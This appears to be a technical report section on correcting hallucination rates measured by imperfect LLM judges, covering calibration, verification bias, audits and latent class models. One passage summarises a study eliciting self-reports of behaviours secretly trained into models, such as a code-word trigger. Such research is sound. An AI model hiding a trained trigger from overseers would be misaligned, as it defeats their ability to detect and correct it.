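Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering of the corrections holds generally. With large random samples and a judge better than chance, basic prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either, and for yes-or-no labels no other standard method can have a lower variance in large samples. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from basic prediction-powered inference. When the judge was right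 only 60% of the time on each kind of item, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of models. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But those human votes alone would give a 90% interval only about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. The judges' Youden indexes were between 0.14 and 0.46, far below those of the best fact-checking judges.

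An important advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the calibration set can contain a different share of false claims from the claims under test. It only requires the checker to catch false claims and pass true ones at the same rates in both sets. Prediction-powered inference requires the checker's average error to be the same in both, and that average changes with the share of false claims.

For example, a tester might build a calibration set that is half false in order to measure sensitivity well. The example checker would wrongly flag 3% of the true half and miss 15% of the false half, so on average it would understate the rate in this set by 6 points. If the true rate for the tested model is 1%, the apparent rate would average 3.8%, and adding 6 points would give 9.8%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1% on average. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the tested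 model's accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

The choice therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the claims under test, PPI++ is better. If the only labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, prediction-powered inference isn't valid, and Rogan-Gladen is valid only if the checker's error rates are the same on the new claims.

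### How many labels a judge can save

Even the best correction needs human labels, and the number a judge can save has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the saving as the number of labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it. They show that no unbiased method can do better than:

maximum saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

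Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The limit assumes random sampling, yes-or-no verdicts and no further information about each item. It holds even if the judge labels infinitely many items, because people still have to measure the judge's average error.

Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The example checker is right about 97% of the time, so this limit applies when the model is right 99% of the time. The saving factor for that model is only 1.2, so 200 labels with the checker are worth about 244 without it. For a model that is right only 70% of the time, the checker is more accurate than the model, and the factor is 3.4.

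A more general version of the theorem covers better judges. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, the saving factor can't exceed 2/ε. To cut human labelling by 90%, a judge would have to make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the judge could be wrong on at most 0.2% of claims.

A checker can have high agreement with people without reducing the number of human labels needed. One that flags a random 1% of this model's claims agrees with the truth about 98% of the time, and its apparent rate is correct on average. But it saves no labels, because its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

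Dorner and colleagues estimated the maximum factors on MMLU, using each judge's own answers in place of the key, and on MT-Bench, where people compare chatbot responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give its confidence as a probability raised the factor somewhat. They also report that in earlier applications of prediction-powered inference, the effective number of labels rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

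These experiments may understate the savings possible in fact-checking with a reliable answer key. A judge on MMLU had to know the answer, whereas a SimpleQA judge only has to compare a response with the stored answer. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than answering. The limit is more likely to apply to long answers about obscure subjects, where the checker has to find the evidence itself.

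### Corrections in practice

Expert labels take a lot of work to collect. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combination of the three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

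The ratings took 469 hours, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that pace, a calibration set of 200 items would take about 32 hours of expert time, and the 6,500 true claims in the earlier example would take more than 1,000. Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into a benchmark that applies the same criteria automatically, so that later models don't need new expert review. The existing ratings could also help calibrate an automated grader, although the grader's error rates might differ on reviews by newer models.

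Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describe a more flexible approach in *Skewed Score* (2025). Their Bayesian regression uses grades from both people and automated graders, and models each grade as depending on who gave it and on features of the item, such as its length or the model that wrote it. It can estimate the quality of the models and the bias of the graders together, with uncertainty for both. It can also show whether an automated grader favours long answers or those of a particular model.

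Bayesian methods of this kind can't produce negative rates, because they consider only rates between 0% and 100%. But the simplest regression assumes that the automated grader has one constant bias, usually expressed as a factor that multiplies the odds of a flag. The example checker's bias varies with the share of claims that are false. It flags 3.8% of claims when 1% are false, which nearly quadruples the odds, and 27.6% when 30% are false, which slightly lowers them. The regression can allow for this by estimating a separate bias for each model, which requires human grades for each model.

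The rate can't be corrected if the checker misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check was supposed to fail conversations that had gone wrong. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check had not marked any of the conversations as failed. The detection rate across several pooled batches was about 18%.

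When a checker flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the specificity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is correct if the checker's sensitivity might be zero, as it might have been here. But if the sensitivity were known to be 20%, zero flags in 100 independent conversations would be good evidence that fewer than about 15% were defective.

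Zhang and colleagues also calculate what the true rate would be if such a checker flagged 10% of conversations. With a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.22 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they had not measured the specificity and their sensitivity figure is based on kinds of problem instead of individual conversations. The lower limit also depends on the specificity range they chose. If the specificity were 0.90, false alarms would account for all the flags and the corrected rate would be zero.

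In this case, fixing the checker was easier than correcting the rate. The system's LLM judge wrote notes on suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and most of those notes described real types of defect, such as mishandled order confirmations. But the judge could score only three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalization), so it filed nearly all of these problems under tone. Its scores and notes had no effect on the final pass-or-fail decision. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

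## What goes wrong when people check only some of the answers?

Reviewing claims by hand takes a lot of work, so people often spend most of their time on the claims a checker has flagged. If a tester then treats the reviewed claims as a fair sample, the checker appears to catch almost every falsehood. This distortion is called verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises when researchers use software to find patients with a rare condition in medical records. The researchers often read the charts of every patient the software picks out, but read only some of the other patients' charts, or none.

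### Verification bias and the Begg-Greenes correction

Suppose a checker flags 500 of 10,000 claims. People review all 500 and find that 400 are false. They also review a random sample of 200 of the 9,500 claims the checker passed and find that 4 are false.

| | Found false | Found true | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Passed | 4 | 196 | 9,300 | 9,500 |

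The reviewers found 404 false claims, and the checker had flagged 400 of them, so its sensitivity seems to be 99%. They also found 296 true claims, and the checker had passed only 196 of them, so its specificity seems to be 66%. Both figures are badly wrong, because people reviewed every claim the checker flagged but only about one in 48 of the claims it passed.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the fact that the reviewed claims are a fair sample of the flagged claims and, separately, of the passed ones. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the formulas. Let *N*<sub>F</sub> and *N*<sub>P</sub> be the numbers of flagged and passed claims, and let *f*<sub>F</sub> and *f*<sub>P</sub> be the shares of each that reviewers find to be false. Then:

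sensitivity = *N*<sub>F</sub> *f*<sub>F</sub> / (*N*<sub>F</sub> *f*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>P</sub>)

specificity = *N*<sub>P</sub> (1 − *f*<sub>P</sub>) / [*N*<sub>F</sub> (1 − *f*<sub>F</sub>) + *N*<sub>P</sub> (1 − *f*<sub>P</sub>)]

In the example, 2% of the reviewed passed claims were false, which implies about 190 false claims among all 9,500 that passed. Adding the 400 false claims the checker caught gives a total of 590, a true rate of 5.9%. The checker's sensitivity is therefore 68%, and its specificity is 99%. A tester who reviewed only the flagged claims would have reported a rate of 4%.

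The predictive values need no correction. However many of each people review, 80% of the flagged claims are false and about 98% of the passed claims are true. Reviewing only the flagged claims can therefore show how often a flag is right, but not how many false claims the checker missed.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the four false claims that reviewers found among the 200 passed claims they checked. With the interval that Tang and colleagues recommend, the sensitivity could be from 45% to 85%, and the true rate from 4.7% to 9.0%. Reviewers would have to check about 2,600 passed claims to estimate the sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Even if they had found no false claims among the 200, as many as 1.5% of the passed claims could be false, and the sensitivity could be as low as 74%.

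### When reviewers choose which claims to check

The correction assumes that, among claims with the same verdict, people are as likely to review a false claim as a true one. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, because they treat the truth about unreviewed claims as missing data. Choosing claims by lottery guarantees that the assumption holds. It fails if reviewers pick the passed claims that look suspicious or set aside the claims they can't settle.

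Suppose the reviewers in the example had picked the 200 passed claims themselves, and their instincts made them three times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one. The 4 false claims they found would then imply only about 64 among all 9,500, and the sensitivity would be 86%. If they had instead avoided hard claims and been only a third as likely to pick a false one, there would be about 548 false claims, and the sensitivity would be 42%. The reviewers' counts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which sensitivity is right. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that tries a range of plausible ratios and reports the highest and lowest results.

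They also work through real data on a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, 471 went on to have an angiogram, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. These included 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Angiogram patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg-Greenes correction | 81.9% | 59.2% |
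| Model in which the choice of patients can also depend on the disease | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The correction made the estimated sensitivity much lower, and dropping the missing-at-random assumption lowered it by another 11 points. Nobody knows which corrected figure is closer to the true sensitivity, because 82% of the patients never had an angiogram.

When the assumption fails, recorded information can sometimes fix the problem. For example, if reviewers check medical claims more often than historical ones, a tester can apply the correction to each topic separately and add up the results. This doesn't help if reviewers chose which answers to check based on a hunch that nobody wrote down.

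### Rechecking only the disagreements

A tester who doubts the human labels may recheck them wherever they conflict with the checker. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, run a third test on the samples where the two disagree, and accept its result as the truth. They don't retest the samples where the two agree.

Rechecking only the claims on which a checker and a human labeller disagree misses errors when the two agree on a wrong answer. It seems efficient because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. In the earlier example based on Foody's figures, the checker is right on about 80% of 1,000 claims and the human labeller on about 90%. Suppose an infallible expert now rechecks every disagreement.

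| | True value | Before the recheck | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 84% |
| Specificity | 80% | 79% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| **Shared errors** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Specificity | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |

When the errors are independent, the recheck helps a lot, but the checker still looks slightly better than it is. The expert never sees the 20 claims that the checker and the labeller both got wrong, so those count as successes. When the checker repeats all of the labeller's mistakes, all 100 errors are shared and the recheck changes nothing. The expert would find that the labeller was right in every disagreement, so the labels would seem very reliable even though a tenth of them are wrong.

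The recheck can also only raise the checker's measured accuracy, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If someone settled the 260 disagreements in the independent case by tossing a coin, measured accuracy would rise from 74% to about 87%.

Statisticians have criticised the method for decades. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) calls it biased and unscientific, and disputes its defenders' claim that it gives less biased estimates of specificity than a comparison with bacterial culture. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, singles it out in a discussion of inappropriate practices in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts typically advise against it.

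Researchers still use this method, with varying degrees of care. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disagreements between a new test and the reference methods, of which 34 remained unresolved. It then recalculated the share of positive samples that the new test had detected, which rose to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements, but it reported the findings separately and left the original sensitivity and specificity unchanged. That seems better, because readers can see why the tests disagreed without getting an inflated score.

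A simple fix, proposed by Meier in 1998, is to retest a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* builds on this proposal and gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity for the design without assuming that the two tests err independently.

### The GPT-5 factuality grader

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an LLM grader with web access that looks for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims it had extracted from the answers, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and concluded that it was good enough to use.

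There is a good argument for part of this conclusion. When the grader and a person agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect which of them is more accurate. If the grader was right in 70% of the disagreements, then the disagreements would include errors by the grader on 7.5% of all claims and errors by people on 17.5%. Any errors they shared would add equally to both figures, so the grader would still be more accurate by 10 points. If the inspection was sound, OpenAI was right to reject the idea that people are the standard and the grader is wrong a quarter of the time. OpenAI did not recalculate the 75% figure.

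But the grader can be more accurate than the people and still make many errors. If both made the same errors on another 10% of claims, the grader would be wrong on 17.5%, and inspecting disagreements would never reveal the shared errors. Such errors are quite likely here, since people who look up a claim may well find the same web pages as the grader. OpenAI's recheck of SimpleQA and the validation of SAFE have the same gap because they looked only at disagreements, and so do benchmarks that developers revise only when someone disputes an answer.

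The 75% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims people and the grader each called false. Chance agreement would be 82% if both had flagged 10% of the claims, but only 50% if both had flagged half. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people assessed or what share they or the grader flagged. Because the grader chose the claims, the validation can't detect false statements that the grader failed to extract.

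These problems have less effect on the system card's main results, which are comparisons between models. According to OpenAI, the share of false claims was 26% lower for the fast version of GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models in a pair, these percentages if anything understate the improvement, because false alarms shrink relative differences. The error rates themselves remain uncertain. Rechecking a couple of hundred randomly chosen agreements would have shown whether shared errors were a serious problem.

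### Clinical notes and incorporation bias

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) give much more detailed figures in *Objectify, Don't Delete*. They work at Suki, a company whose software drafts medical notes from recordings of appointments. Three clinicians divided up 40 reference notes from ACI-bench, a public test set, and marked every sentence that the transcript didn't support. They couldn't see the verdicts of the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. An adjudicator then settled all 150 sentences on which the judge and the clinician disagreed.

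The number of sentences labelled as hallucinations rose from 44 to 102, out of 1,878. The judge's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and its positive predictive value, rose from 0.34 to 0.72. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Before adjudication | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as hallucinations | 44 | 102 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 38 | 102 |
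| Sensitivity | 86% | 100% |
| Share of the judge's 182 flags upheld | 21% | 56% |

The adjudicator upheld 64 of the 144 flags that only the judge had raised, and rejected all six hallucinations that only a clinician had marked. The clinicians had missed many real problems. In one case, a note recorded a left wrist injury for a patient with pain in the right arm. Without adjudication, the judge would have seemed much less accurate than it was.

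But the judge's sensitivity of 100% largely results from the method, because nobody adjudicated the 1,690 sentences that neither the judge nor the clinician had marked. If 2% of those sentences contain a hallucination, the judge's sensitivity is 75%. The judge and the clinician probably both missed some hallucinations, because a second clinician who relabelled ten of the notes marked more problems than the first. The two clinicians agreed only moderately on which sentences were hallucinations (kappa 0.41).

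The adjudicator could also see the judge's output. *Incorporation bias* occurs when a checker's verdict influences the label used to evaluate it. Suppose a checker judges 80% of claims correctly, and an otherwise perfect reviewer accepts its verdict without checking the claim a fifth of the time. A fifth of the checker's mistakes are then counted as correct, and its measured accuracy rises to 84%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the judge's corrected positive predictive value as an upper limit.

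Hiding everything the checker produced also has a drawback, because reviewers may need its evidence to recognise an error. A reasonable compromise is to show reviewers the relevant passages without the verdict, and to mix in passages for claims that the checker passed. Otherwise, reviewers can infer that the checker probably flagged any claim they are asked to review.

Gupta and colleagues published their revised labels but did not rewrite the notes. They argue that automated repairs would have made the reference a product of the system they were testing.

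### Random audits with known probabilities

The most reliable remedy is to choose claims for human review at random and record each claim's chance of selection. People can review some kinds of claim more often than others, as long as every claim has some chance of selection and the analysis weights each reviewed claim by 1 divided by that chance. In the first example, each flagged claim counts once and each reviewed passed claim counts 47.5 times. The four false claims found among the reviewed passed claims therefore represent 190, the same number that the Begg-Greenes correction gives.

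A tester can often improve on this by predicting how likely each claim is to be false, using anything known about all the claims, such as the checker's verdict, its confidence or the topic. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use a formula known as augmented inverse-probability weighting to estimate how often AI agents succeed at tasks. For a hallucination rate over *n* claims, it becomes:

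estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*m*<sub>i</sub> + (*R*<sub>i</sub> / φ<sub>i</sub>) × (*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)]

- *m*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted chance that claim *i* is false.
- *R*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if people review the claim and 0 if they don't.
- φ<sub>i</sub> is the claim's chance of selection for review.
- *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the reviewers find the claim false and 0 if they find it true.

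The formula starts with the predictions for all claims, then uses the reviewed claims to correct for the predictions' average error. Suppose the tester predicts that 1% of the 9,500 passed claims are false, or 95 claims. At that rate, 2 of the 200 reviewed claims would be false, but people found 4. Each reviewed claim represents 47.5 passed claims, so the 2 extra false claims add another 95, for a total of 190. If the tester had predicted 5%, the estimate would start at 475 and fall by 285, which also gives 190.

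As the example shows, a bad prediction doesn't bias the result. This holds as long as the tester knows each claim's exact chance of review and doesn't use a claim's own label to predict that label. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but only if they separate likely false claims from likely true ones within the passed group. Prediction-powered inference is essentially the special case in which every claim has the same chance of review.

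In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this method kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points for every agent. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

Those intervals are valid only if the tester decides in advance when to stop. Ameur and colleagues also simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A tester who stops as soon as the result looks good can therefore easily get a misleading result. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring contained the true value every time in 99.5% of the audits, but they were wider.

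### Which claims to audit

Labels are most informative for claims whose truth is hard to predict. If a claim is almost certainly true, reviewing it usually confirms what the tester already expected. The best allocation makes a claim's chance of review proportional to √[*m*(1 − *m*)], where *m* is again the predicted chance that the claim is false. A claim with a 50% chance of being false should be about five times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 1% chance.

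Ameur and colleagues give every claim a minimum chance of review. This matters because predictions can be wrong. If a claim predicted to be safe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and it was selected and found to be false, it would count as 1,000 false claims, so the estimate would vary widely from one audit to the next. If it had no chance of selection, the audit could never find errors of that kind.

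In the first example, people reviewed 700 claims in total. The table shows how precisely they could have measured the true rate of 5.9% with the same number of reviews. The last row applies if the checker reports low confidence in 1,500 of the claims it passes, including 150 of the 190 false ones.

| How people choose the 700 claims | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| All 500 flagged claims and 200 passed ones | ±1.8 points |
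| 700 claims at random, ignoring the checker | ±1.7 points |
| 92 flagged and 608 passed | ±1.1 points |
| 115 flagged, 259 passed with low confidence, 326 other passed | ±0.8 points |

For measuring a hallucination rate, reviewing every flagged claim is slightly worse than ignoring the checker. The 500 flagged claims are only 5% of the total, so the main uncertainty is how many of the other 9,500 are false. Reviewing every flag makes sense if the aim is to correct the errors among the flagged claims.

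These gains are large because most of the false claims are in two small groups. But in simulations by Ameur and colleagues, even the ideal allocation reduced variance by only about 7% compared with reviewing all cases with equal probability. Testers also have to estimate the ideal allocation from a pilot sample, and with 20,000 cases the estimated allocation gained almost nothing. Tang and colleagues found that targeting helped when the missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups, but made little difference when the risk scores were weak. A tester without a good measure of uncertainty can reasonably simply sample flagged and passed claims at fixed rates.

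### Two audits that used weights

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, manually audited the claims that an AI checker flagged and some that it accepted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim in the answers with passages from European treatment guidelines. The checker flagged 606 claims over several runs and search settings. The audit confirmed only 284 (47%) as hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest mostly reflected other sources or different editions.

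To look for missed errors, the researchers first had GPT-5.4 judge 300 accepted claims again. It disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289 chosen at random, without seeing any model's verdict:

| | Accepted claims | Reviewed | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by GPT-5.4 | 11 | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

Pooling the reviews gives 5 errors in 100 claims, or 5%. But disputed claims made up 11% of the reviewed claims and less than 4% of the accepted ones. Weighting disputed and undisputed claims by their shares of the accepted claims gives 11/300 × 27.3% + 289/300 × 2.2%, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling would have overstated the error rate roughly threefold, but by their own counts the factor is about 1.6. The share of disputed claims was three times too high in the reviewed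 sample.

The reported 3.2% "miss rate" is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of wrong claims that the checker missed. At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 errors, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. On those figures, the checker caught only about 39% of all errors, although the interval for the number of missed errors allows anything from 23% to 75%. The two reviews also used slightly different standards, since the doctor judged clinical correctness and the audit of flags looked for contradictions with the guidelines.

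One step in the audit of the flagged claims was also one-sided. The researchers grouped repeated claims together, and the doctor rechecked the 62 groups they had provisionally labelled as hallucinations and rejected three of those labels. The doctor didn't recheck the groups labelled as checker errors, so this step could only lower the number of hallucinations. Some of the checker-error labels may deserve another look, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the original checker on 113 of the 235 claims.

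In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used weights to correct a hallucination rate directly. They studied two methods for getting a model to describe behaviour that someone has secretly trained into it, such as replying in French whenever a code word appears. A response counts as a hallucination if it describes a distinctive behaviour that the model doesn't have. Their LLM judges classified 59% of responses as hallucinations with an existing method, Introspection Adapters, and 29% with their own method, SAR.

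To check this, six raters labelled a sample of 97 responses that the first judge had rejected as descriptions of the real behaviour. The raters were the first author, three volunteers and two AI models, though not all of the volunteers labelled every response. None of them saw the judges' verdicts or which method had produced a response. The researchers had drawn the sample separately from each verdict category, such as "hallucinated behaviour" or "ordinary chatbot claim", so that rare categories were well represented. They then undid the unequal sampling:

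corrected share = Σ (category's share of all rejected responses × share of raters' votes in that category for "made-up behaviour")

Multiplying the result by the share of responses that the first judge had rejected gives the corrected hallucination rate:

| Source of the labels | Introspection Adapters | SAR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 59% | 29% | 2.03 |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 1.67 |
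| Two AI raters | 60% | 37% | 1.62 |
| Three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 1.27 |

SAR still has the lower rate in every row, but its advantage shrinks. Kutsyk and Zieliński still say that SAR "roughly halves" the rate, which overstates the improvement, since the ratio is between 1.27 and 1.67 and halving would require a ratio of 2.

The correction to the hallucination rates covers only the second of two judging stages. It leaves unchanged the first judge's decisions about which responses described the real behaviour. In a separate sample, a majority of the human raters upheld only 64% of the responses that this judge had accepted. Some of the others may be hallucinations that the corrected rates still leave out.

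Kutsyk and Zieliński weighted the hallucination rates but not the judge's sensitivity, which they report as 51% to 56%. Their sample contains too many responses from the categories that the judge did not label as hallucinations, so it overstates the share of hallucinations that the judge missed. The weighted rates suggest that the judge caught about three quarters of the hallucinations among the rejected responses.

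## Can truth be estimated with no trusted key at all?

If several checkers have labelled the same claims, a tester can use how often they agree to estimate the hallucination rate and each checker's sensitivity and specificity, without any trusted labels. This works only if the checkers make their mistakes independently, but LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

Statisticians call this approach a *latent class model*, because it treats the truth of each claim as a hidden (latent) class that the verdicts reflect imperfectly. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979 as a way to estimate how often individual doctors err when nobody knows the right answer for any patient. AI researchers still use it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, fits it to the yes-or-no verdicts of LLM judges to measure how uncertain a panel is about each item.

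The standard model assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among false claims, or among true ones, one checker's mistake makes another's no more likely. If two checkers each miss 15% of false claims, about 2% of false claims should get past both. The checkers' verdicts can then be correlated only because both respond to the truth, so the strength of the correlation shows how accurate they are.

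### Equations and unknowns

The data must supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The true rate is one unknown, and each checker adds two, its sensitivity and its specificity. *K* checkers can produce 2<sup>*K*</sup> patterns of verdicts on a claim. The shares of claims with each pattern add up to 100%, so only 2<sup>*K*</sup> − 1 of those shares are independent.

| Design | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
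|---|---|---|
| One checker, one set of claims | 1 | 3 |
| Two checkers, one set of claims | 3 | 5 |
| Two checkers, two sets of claims | 6 | 6 |
| Three checkers, one set of claims | 7 | 7 |

Running two checkers on one set of claims is not enough to estimate how many of the claims are false. Suppose each checker flags 29% of the claims, and 16.25% of the claims are flagged by both. These figures could arise if 20% of the claims were false and both checkers had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. They could also arise if 50% were false and both checkers had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 99%.

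In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that adding a second population can make it possible to estimate diagnostic tests' error rates without a trusted key. Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012), in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, describe the two conditions: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, and each test must have the same error rates in both. For claims, the populations could be the outputs of two models. The second model's outputs add three numbers to the data but only one unknown, the share of its claims that are true.

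Suppose the two checkers above each flag 43% of the second model's claims, and both flag the same 30.25%. If their sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the second model's true rate is 40% and they should both flag 30.25%, which matches. If their sensitivity is 57% and their specificity is 99%, the true rate would have to be 75%, and they should both flag only 24.4%. The second set of claims rules out a sensitivity of 57% with a specificity of 99%.

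Equal error rates across groups are hard to guarantee. Pereira and colleagues applied six tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, to 90 blood donors. They put donors with inconclusive results from an earlier screening in one group and everyone else in the other. The inconclusive donors may well be harder to test accurately, in which case the error rates would differ between the groups. The study also reports that two of the tests, used together, would miss only 0.0002% of infections. A sample of 90 people is too small to show that directly, so the figure depends on assuming that the two tests, which come from the same laboratory, have no tendency to miss the same patients.

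### Solving the three-checker case

With three checkers, the solution needs only the *covariance* of each pair and one *third moment*. The covariance of two checkers is the share of claims that both flag, minus the share they would both flag by chance. To get the third moment, a tester scores each verdict 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, subtracts the checker's average score, multiplies the three results for each claim, and averages over all claims. Let *p* be the true rate and *J*<sub>1</sub>, *J*<sub>2</sub> and *J*<sub>3</sub> the Youden indexes. Ameur and colleagues show that under conditional independence:

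covariance of checkers 1 and 2 = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub>

third moment = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) × *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>3</sub>

Dividing the third moment by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the Youden indexes:

*V* = (1 − 2*p*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Solving for *p* gives two answers:

*p* = 1/2 ± √[1/4 − 1/(4 + *V*²)]

Suppose 20% of claims are false and every Youden index is 0.7. Each covariance is 0.16 × 0.49, or 0.0784, and the third moment is 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.343, or 0.0329. A tester who sees only the verdicts can calculate these two numbers and then work backwards:

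1. *V* = 0.0329 / 0.0784<sup>1.5</sup> = 1.5.
2. 1 / (4 + 1.5²) = 0.16, and √(0.25 − 0.16) = 0.3, so the true rate is either 20% or 80%.
3. At 80%, the checkers would have to flag true claims more often than false ones. Assuming that they are better than chance leaves 20%.
4. The squared Youden index is 0.0784 / 0.16 = 0.49, which gives 0.7.
5. If each checker flags 29% of claims, then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, comes from its ability to detect false claims. The other 15% is its false-alarm rate, so its specificity is 85% and its sensitivity is also 85%.

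Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the same solution in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, though their working paper misprints the minus sign inside the square root as a plus. They found it odd that the estimated rate depends only on *V* and not directly on how often the checkers flag claims. One explanation is that *V* is the skewness of the hidden class, which measures how unevenly claims are split between true and false. When false claims are rare, the checkers agree on many claims that none of them flag and a few that all of them flag.

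The method would save a lot of human labeling if its assumptions held. If a model were wrong 1% of the time, and three independent checkers each had the sensitivity (85%) and specificity (97%) used in earlier sections, their verdicts on 10,000 claims would give the model's error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. People would have to label about 5,800 random claims to get the same precision.

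### The fitting loop

Real data rarely fit the equations exactly, and with more than three checkers there are more equations than unknowns. Dawid and Skene therefore used *expectation-maximisation*, a loop that alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Make a first guess about which claims are false, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the share of false claims and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.
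3. Use those figures to calculate the chance that each claim is false, given the verdicts on it. Multiply the true rate by each checker's chance of giving its verdict if the claim is false. Do the same for a true claim, starting from 1 minus the true rate, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
4. Return to step 2, counting a claim with a 74% chance of being false as 0.74 of a false claim. Stop when the figures no longer change.

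With the three checkers from the example and 10,000 claims, the loop runs as follows:

| Checkers that flag the claim | Claims | Chance false, first guess | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,255 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Two | 1,109 | 100% | 74% | 59% |
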